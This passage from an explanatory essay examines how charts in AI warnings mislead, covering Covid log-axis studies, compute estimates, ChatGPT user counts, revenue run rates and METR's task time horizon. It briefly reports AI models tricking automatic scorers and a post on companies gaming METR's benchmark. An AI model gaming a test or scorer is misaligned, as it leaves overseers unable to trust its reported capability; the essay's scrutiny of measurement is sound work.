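Romano and colleagues, however, concluded that the axis changed both worry and policy preferences. Yet a simple comparison of their two randomly assigned groups shows almost no difference in policy preferences. The linear group wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two days longer, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The groups were nearly identical in their support for closing businesses at all, their willingness to wear masks and their support for a tax to pay for masks. The difference in worry about the health crisis came closest to statistical significance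 (p = 0.08).

Larger effects appear only after the researchers adjust for people's other answers, including whether they had read the charts correctly. With the fullest adjustment, the linear group wanted businesses closed about 15 days longer than the log group. But people gave those answers after seeing the chart, and the type of axis strongly affected what they answered. The adjustment therefore compares the few people who understood the log chart with the many who understood the linear one. Those few may have been better at mathematics or more careful, so the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

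Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears when reading a chart, making predictions from it and forming opinions about policy are considered separately. Both studies are consistent with the choice of axis having little or no effect on which policies people want, and Sevi and colleagues did not test whether people could read the charts. But Romano and colleagues also cite an American experiment by Ryan and Evers in which the axis did affect policy preferences, so it remains unsettled whether there is an effect.

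Changing what people believe about the growth itself may have more influence. Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with Americans in March 2020 for their paper *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they were not simply playing down the size of the outbreak.

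In the second study, some participants first read three sentences warning them that cases were doubling every three days, not rising at a steady pace. The warning made their guesses more accurate, and they supported social distancing more than people who had not read it (p = 0.019). But they may have been reacting to an alarming fact as much as to a correction of their intuition.

The third study dealt with that problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Some people then estimated the total 15 days ahead in one go, while others did so in five three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and they again supported distancing more (p = 0.024). Both groups had the same facts, so this is better evidence that understanding exponential growth can change opinions.

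### Ways to reduce misreading

Wording can reduce the bias even without a chart. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told Swiss students that a country had 974 infections and asked some of them how many it would have in 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. Students who read that infections were growing by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, and students who read that they were doubling every three days gave 256,000. Two thirds of the second group still guessed too low, but their median answer was off by a factor of four, compared with 67 in the first group.

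Other students, from a total of 459, estimated how long it would take to reach a million infections. With either wording, the median answer was the correct one, 30 days. Only 21% of those who read the doubling time overestimated how long it would take.

Part of this improvement is arithmetical. A student who answers 33 days is off by a whole doubling but wrong by only 10%, whereas the same mistake would halve an answer given in infections. The format is still useful for anyone who needs to know how much time is left.

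People who warn about AI already use both formats. Sanders gave the Senate a doubling time, and Fox gave policymakers dates for week-long, month-long and year-long tasks. If the results carry over, their audiences should find the arithmetic easier than with a yearly growth rate, but they still couldn't tell from the wording whether the growth will continue.

A short lesson on reading charts may also help. After their first test, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave the students two explanatory slides and new versions of the charts with more gridlines and labels. In the linear group, the share who picked the right path for Czech cases rose from 61% to 93%. In the log group, the share who read the day 6 value correctly rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students.

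The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the gain may have come from the clearer charts or from a second attempt. The researchers add that the slides may simply have prompted people to look more carefully. Still, extra labels between 100 and 1,000 are easy to add and address the exact mistake many students made.

None of these researchers tested a linear and a log chart side by side, or drew a band of uncertainty around a forecast. Both are sensible to try on AI charts, but the Covid experiments don't show whether they would work. A band might make readers more cautious about a trend, or readers might ignore it and follow the line in the middle.

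### From epidemics to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested what ordinary readers understand from charts of AI growth, and no one seems to have compared a warning about AI with and without its chart. Claims about how people read METR's chart therefore rest mostly on anecdotes and inferences from research on other topics.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that used text rather than a chart. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang gave Americans a passage in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions. Three groups read that this would happen in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group, according to UC Merced, received no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read about rapid progress expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. A curve might persuade people more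 than a date alone because it shows them some of the evidence, or less because they have to interpret it.

Other research on AI warnings can't isolate a chart's effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Such a survey can show that people's views changed, but not which chart or argument changed them. A registered trial called *Anticipating AI*, on beliefs about technological progress, was due to finish at the end of September 2026. Its organizers withheld the design until completion so that participants would not learn of it.

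Corrections that worked for Covid may work less well for AI. Lammers and colleagues think their instructions succeeded, where earlier attempts had failed, partly because the virus threatened people personally and was constantly in the news. Someone who doesn't expect AI to affect their own life has less reason to work through five steps of doubling.

The quantity on the axis of METR's chart is also harder to understand than a count of Covid cases. A Covid case is one infected person, so someone who reads 300 cases off a chart knows roughly what that means. Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as an application of item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that examiners use to estimate ability from right and wrong answers. A person can correctly read 12 hours off METR's chart and still mistake it for the length of task a model completes reliably, as some journalists have.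 The Covid experiments did not test for this kind of mistake.

AI forecasts also cover much longer periods than these experiments did. Hutzler and colleagues asked for forecasts only ten days ahead and assumed that new public health measures would have little effect in that time. The outbreak in Schonger and Sele's question doubled ten times in 30 days. GPT-5's time horizon would have to double about nine times to reach a working year, which would take 3.7 years at 148 days per doubling. Investment, chips, training methods and laws could all change over those years.

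Epidemiologists also know why infections grow exponentially and why that growth stops. Each infected person can infect others, so more infections lead to more new ones until people change their behaviour or too few are left to infect. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all exponential growth is limited by some capacity, so a logistic curve may be more suitable in the long run. Researchers have no equally well-tested explanation for the growth of AI time horizons, and nobody knows where a ceiling would be.

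In the experiments with invented outbreaks, the researchers decided how the growth would continue, so they could mark a low guess as wrong. They would also have counted a student as biased if she answered 15,000 because she expected frightened people to stay at home. Someone who guesses below METR's trend line may be underestimating exponential growth or may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and we can't tell which from the guess alone.

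## Charts of computing power, users and revenue

Growth is more likely to slow for some quantities than for others. Computing power costs money, so its growth depends on how much more companies can spend each year. The number of users cannot exceed the number of people. Charts of computing power, users and revenue all appear in warnings about AI, but none of them measures what AI can do.

### How researchers estimate training compute

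Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. When a company doesn't publish the total, outsiders have to estimate it, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways of doing so.

Epoch AI prefers to start from the size of the model and of its training data. For most language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

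The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes four more.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. OpenAI trained one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100 chips, which can each perform 125 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved 30% of that speed, the training used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

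The methods agree well when both are possible. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applied them to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the boom in deep learning. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 0.0058. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.)

Neither method works without inputs such as parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about computing resources.

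Epoch AI fills some of the gaps with leaks and second-hand reports. For other models, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute has usually gone into models with similar scores. It estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus this way. A chart that used such estimates to show that compute improves benchmark scores would be circular, and Epoch AI warns researchers to leave them out of that kind of analysis.

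Epoch AI also labels each estimate by its likely error. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is speculative. At the current rate, computing power takes about 26 months to grow by a factor of 31, so a speculative estimate could be too high or too low by more than two years of growth. Fitting a line through many models averages out some of these errors, but not an error that all the estimates share, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently companies run their chips.

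### The 3.4-month doubling of 2018

OpenAI's 2018 analysis charted exponential growth in training compute, as METR's chart later did for task length. It covered 15 systems, from AlexNet to DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI pointed out that a two-year doubling time, as in Moore's law, would have yielded only a sevenfold increase.

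OpenAI used the chart to warn that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use. It conceded that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long the trend could continue before it became unaffordable. The computing used in the largest experiment was growing tenfold roughly every year, while the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If the American government were willing to spend 1% of GDP on one experiment, the share it once spent on the Manhattan Project, the limit would be about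 $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. The trend would reach that limit in five or six years.

A private company would reach its limit sooner, in about four years. Carey acknowledged that radically cheaper chips could extend the trend, but to no more than ten years unless the economy changed drastically. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a House of Representatives committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware.

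*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University, also projected the cost of training, using the prices of rented chips. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, one run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027.

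Lohn and Musser's figures suggest that growth had already slowed. GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, compared with 20,000 on the trend line, which put it about eight months behind. Yet they also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. A shortfall of that size is easy to overlook on a log chart spanning eight years.

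### What later series found

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems and found much slower growth than OpenAI had. They also cite an analysis by Lyzhov, who added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and concluded that growth had stalled after 2018. Epoch AI has continued the series and published its latest figures in *Trends in AI* (2026).

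| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to a change in late 2015, when large companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. A series that ended soon after the change looked very steep, while one that started at that point looked flat because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Their own trend for the largest models is based on 16 systems, which they chose by intuition and justified statistically afterwards.

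Epoch AI's estimate of 5× growth a year has a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. This uncertainty compounds, so five years of growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 at the low end of the interval and about 7,800 at the high end.

The critics were right that the 2018 pace could not last. Lohn and Musser's trend line would have reached about five billion petaflop/s-days by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about six million petaflop/s-days, roughly 900 times less. But that is still about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 took, so anyone who read "this trend must break" to mean that growth was nearly over would have greatly underestimated it.

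The same kind of limit applies to the current trend. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives almost exactly the fivefold growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from spending. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year from there, a training run would reach Carey's limit of $200 billion in the spring of 2030.

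Other sources of growth may run out earlier. Developers have been training their models for longer, which has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that training runs of more than about nine months are inefficient and expects those for frontier models to reach that length around 2027. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's total supply has grown by taking a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI still thinks the main trends are likely to continue through 2030.

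### More compute, better models?

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

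This is because of how OpenAI divided the work between two stages of training. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Until 2024 they typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning then let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

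OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slower and more expensive and because it faced pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models, for example, had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for all research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, counting failed attempts and experiments. For the same model and year, a chart of final training runs would show a fall while a chart of total research compute would show a rise. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger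 model that wrote some of its training data.

Even where more compute does produce a better model, the gain is not proportional. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. With compute C spent as efficiently as possible, they found

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Steady improvement therefore requires exponential growth in compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits this pattern, since it rose linearly while training compute was growing fivefold a year.

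Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. A compute chart would not show that progress. Such a chart can also make a model look better than it is. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more training compute than most leading models but did not clearly beat the best of them on benchmarks.

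Some warnings overlook these differences. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put doubling times for AI's computing power, performance and investment on one chart, next to Moore's law. They then use a seven-month doubling time for task length to claim that AI becomes "over three times more capable each year" and would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right for task length, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not therefore twice as capable on other measures. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

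### A hundred million users in two months

ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users is probably the most repeated growth claim about AI, and Harris and Raskin put it on a graph in 2023. The figure came from analysts at the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and Reuters spread the estimate in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023).

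UBS relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Similarweb estimated an average of about 13 million visitors a day in January. If both numbers are right, the typical user visited on about four days that month. Such estimates can count the same person twice, once on a phone and once on a laptop. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, which makes the earlier figure plausible but doesn't confirm it.

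Speakers usually compare the two months with the time Instagram took to reach 100 million users. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris said that Instagram took "something like 2 years", while Reuters had given two and a half. The figures differ because the first counts registered users and the second counts monthly active users. Instagram launched in October 2010, had 100 million registered users by September 2012 and announced 100 million monthly active users in February 2013. Only the February 2013 date is comparable with the UBS estimate, which also counts monthly active users.

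Counts of registered users can make growth look even faster. Meta's social network Threads set a record by reaching 100 million sign-ups within five days of its launch in July 2023, much faster than ChatGPT. But people could join with their existing Instagram accounts, and later that month Mark Zuckerberg told employees that fewer than half had stayed.

ChatGPT also had an easier start than the services on the usual chart. It was free and worked in any web browser, whereas Instagram was available only on Apple devices for its first 18 months and Facebook began as a site for students. The internet had roughly 2.5 billion users when Instagram reached 100 million and more than 5 billion when ChatGPT did, so the same share of internet users would have been about 200 million people by then. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 21 months after launch. Its monthly users would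 have reached 200 million earlier, perhaps much earlier. ChatGPT still spread exceptionally fast, but comparing its two months to reach 100 million users with Instagram's 28 exaggerates its lead.

### When a user curve bends

OpenAI's later figures are weekly counts, so they can be compared with each other. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, over 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

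Between March and October the count was doubling every nine or ten months. Over the following year the doubling time lengthened to about 20 months. The number of people added each month also fell, from about 43 million to about 36 million, so the curve flattened even on a linear scale. This drop is more informative than the longer doubling time, because growth can slow in percentage terms while monthly additions keep rising.

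If users had kept doubling every ten months after October 2025, as in the earlier trend, there would have been about 1.7 billion by September 2026. After another two years at that pace, the forecast would have been well above the roughly six billion people who use the internet. User growth had to slow at some point, and these counts suggest that it has begun to.

Three rounded counts can't show at what number ChatGPT's users will level off, though. A new product or a lower price could speed growth up again, and some people who might have joined ChatGPT may be using a competitor instead. The curve describes one company's service, so it could level off while overall AI use keeps growing. Slower user growth also isn't evidence about the models, which can improve while the number of users stays the same.

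### Company revenue and the share of firms using AI

AI companies usually describe their growth with a run rate, which is the revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). At that pace, it doubled about every seven months.

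The figures for 2026 are less certain. In August, The Business Times published *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Near the end of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, from Axios, cited unnamed sources. The two reports probably counted different things, or the August figure was already out of date, since taken literally they imply that OpenAI's revenue was doubling every two months. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, from Reuters, relied on a single source and gave the figure for the end of July.

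Annualizing can also make growth look extreme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter of 2026 (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*), which means they roughly tripled during the quarter. To grow 80-fold over a year, they would have to roughly triple in each of the next three quarters too, and by July the reported run rate did not suggest that Anthropic was on course for that.

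The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows much slower growth. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. OpenAI's revenue run rate at least doubled in roughly the same period. Both figures can be right, because a firm that already uses AI can buy far more of it without changing the Census figure. The survey counts a shop whose owner drafts an occasional email with ChatGPT the same way as a bank that runs thousands of agents. It also leaves out consumers and customers outside the United States, who provide much of the AI companies' revenue.

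The Census figures from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable, because the Bureau changed its question that month. It originally asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The new question covers AI use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% almost at once, mostly because the question was broader.

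Joining the two series would overstate growth. Under the old question, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, doubling every 17 months. Under the new one, it has been doubling every 28 months. A line from the first old figure to the latest new one would show the share doubling every 14 months, faster than in either series. Leaving a gap at November 2025 or drawing two separate lines would avoid the problem.

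### Which risks these curves bear on

Lawmakers use compute as a rough stand-in for danger because they can set a threshold before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and some other frameworks use 10²³. AlphaGo Zero, which topped OpenAI's 2018 chart at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, exceeds the lower threshold even though it could only play Go. A fixed threshold also misses more models as methods improve, because a later model can match an earlier one's abilities with less compute. Regulators can learn more from the compute curve about which companies could build a very capable model than about whether a particular model is dangerous.

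The more users a chatbot has, the more people a fault would reach. If ChatGPT gave seriously harmful advice to one in a million of its users each week, that would be 500 people a week at its March 2025 size and 1,200 at its September 2026 size. Faster growth also leaves regulators less time to act. No legislature could have written rules for ChatGPT in the two months before it reached its first 100 million users, which supports Harris and Raskin's request that companies release new models more slowly. If the number of users doubles every 20 months, a service will have a little more than twice as many by the time legislators pass a law that takes two years.

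Revenue affects risk less directly. It funds the next training run and gives a company a reason to release a model before a competitor does, as Epoch AI thinks happened with GPT-5. Customers who depend on a product also make it harder for a government to withdraw it. The Census series is the better guide to this dependence, although it would be more useful if it recorded what firms do with AI and how easily they could stop.

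These adoption figures cannot show that a system is dangerous. Hundreds of millions of people can use a harmless system, and the pathogen scenario Fox describes needs only one malicious user. An AI system that a company keeps for its own researchers would not appear on a chart of users, however capable it was.

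## What the chart of AI task length measures

METR's chart is meant to show what AI models can do, which charts of computing power, users and revenue leave out. A time horizon is given in minutes or hours and seems to need no explanation, so people repeat it easily and often misread it.

### From tasks to a time horizon

The test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, nearly all involving software. The shortest take people a few seconds. Second Thoughts reports that the original suite included 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. A task of about four minutes might be looking up a fact on Google. One of the longest tasks, described by Marcus, involves a payment program that has to match payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Its instructions are 3,000 words long, and METR's data list the human time as 23 hours and 37 minutes.

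To time people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.) According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

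An AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and use other tools. METR's staff check suspicious runs to see whether the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. The time the model takes doesn't count towards its score.

METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, p is the model's chance of success, and log without a subscript is the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds of success. A higher α means better odds on every task, and β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer.

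At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386. Solving for t gives the two time horizons:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

Suppose an invented model has α = 4.9 and β = 0.7. Its 50% time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and its 80% time horizon is 2^5.02, or about 32 minutes. Each doubling of task length roughly halves the model's odds:

| Human time | Chance of success |
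|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 89% |
| 32 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 67% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 33% |
| 512 minutes | 20% |

METR repeats the fit for each model and plots the horizons against the models' release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit does not use the dates, so the formula does not make the points rise exponentially.

### What a two-hour horizon means

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, thinks people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. He lists the problems in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR.

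The horizon measures how hard a task is by the time it takes a person, but the first misreading treats it as the time an AI system can run unaided. In Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the strategist Ian King writes that the time AI can "stay on task" has been doubling every seven months. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

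A model could have a 40-hour horizon without ever running for more than a day, so anyone who wants to know how long agents work without supervision needs other data. This is a problem for Steinhardt's proposal that governments follow the curve, because he is concerned about agents that work alone for a week.

The horizon also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software for tasks that require a model to see and operate a computer screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those tasks. Kwa estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

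METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so a short horizon may only mean that a field is some years behind. A field whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than software's is between five and seven doublings behind. If its horizon also doubled every 148 days, it would reach software's present level in two to three years.

Even within software, METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. An employee who already knows the code could often do the same work faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a day of that employee's job.

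The third misreading is to treat a 50% success rate as reliable performance. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, is among those who use the word "reliably" for that rate. A model's time horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

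The Decoder noted that older models had about the same 80% time horizon and inferred that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks". But the 27-minute figure may partly result from the formula, which has only two adjustable numbers for each model and so can't fit the results on easy tasks separately from the results on hard ones. If a model starts to solve harder tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and Kwa points out that this can lower the 80% time horizon.

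A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of the same length, including those at its 50% time horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

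This matters to anyone who plans to let a model retry a task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. If the outcome depended only on the task, both attempts would have the same result, and the figure would stay at 50%.

Some work needs a much higher success rate, and Kwa suggests 98% or more where failures are damaging or hard to detect. By the formula, the invented model would reach 99% only on tasks of up to 81 seconds, but METR can't test such a figure. Kwa estimates that testing it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%.

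METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, since METR calculates both horizons from the same two numbers.

### Do the criticisms affect the height or the slope?

If METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans are all wrong by the same factor, the height of the curve is wrong but the doubling time is still correct. An error that grows with task length, or from one year to the next, changes both.

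Witkin objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample for each task is certainly small, and most of the testers attended universities in the world's top 100. The effect on the result is less clear. Kwa says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster, which would make the horizons shorter. Slower testers would make them longer.

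The height of the curve also depends on how METR averages the human times. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, and Kwa calculates that an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If it treated a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the human times would be longer. These choices have little effect on the slope as long as METR applies them consistently.

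Kwa's best defence of the slope is that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR timed the shortest tasks correctly but overestimated longer ones by more and more, up to a factor of two for the longest, the true range would be 12 doublings. The true doubling time would then be only about 8% longer than METR's. Kwa also reports that adding random errors to the human times hardly changed the results.

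This defence is much weaker for the most recent models. Experts supplied the human times for most tasks of eight hours or more, but only about a fifth of the shorter ones. Kwa cites his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Lee lists a horizon of three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, which is two doublings. If the long tasks take people half as long as the experts thought, the newer model's horizon would fall to roughly six hours, which is only one doubling.

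METR has dealt with the shortage of long tasks more successfully. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in its original suite took eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new suite has 31 and gives much narrower intervals for recent models. But adding tasks reduces only random error. If experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, they may overestimate the new ones too.

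Nguyen and Fithian found that, for METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts quite well whether AI models will fail it. For these tasks, that mostly contradicts Marcus, who praises the care METR took over its problems but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. He argues that what is slow for a person can be easy for a computer, and vice versa.

His objection is stronger for other sets of tasks. METR found little connection between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it when the task involves understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a wide range of office and other work that also found a weak connection. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect how long they take, didn't predict whether a model could do them. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

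Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he supports it with a list from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource efficiently. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. For example, code can pass every automatic check and still be too badly organized to use.

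If untidy work reduced every model's horizon by the same factor, it would lower the curve without changing the doubling time. But companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards correct answers. This works best on the kind of task METR uses. Models may therefore be improving faster on METR's tasks than on work that no program can score, which would make the doubling time too short as a measure of general progress.

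METR has no good answer to this criticism yet. Kwa concedes that METR would need tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on to avoid overestimating models' real-world performance, and says such tasks are hard to build. Naam also thinks automatic scoring favours "cut and dry" tasks. Company records of real work are a better test of how large the effect is.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that companies could also train models specifically for METR's test. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but it has published examples and the names of the task collections. A company could write thousands of similar tasks and raise its model's horizon without seeing a private one. It might also do this without aiming at the test, because models that are good at programming sell well.

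### Equal distances and unequal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂(t) with a flexible curve:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

All 26 models share the same function f, and the data determine its shape. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. In a fuller version, the two statisticians also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

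The curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Within that range, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so look the same on METR's log chart.

To check that the flat stretch wasn't an accident of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted their curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this for each group. Both versions predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures they used.

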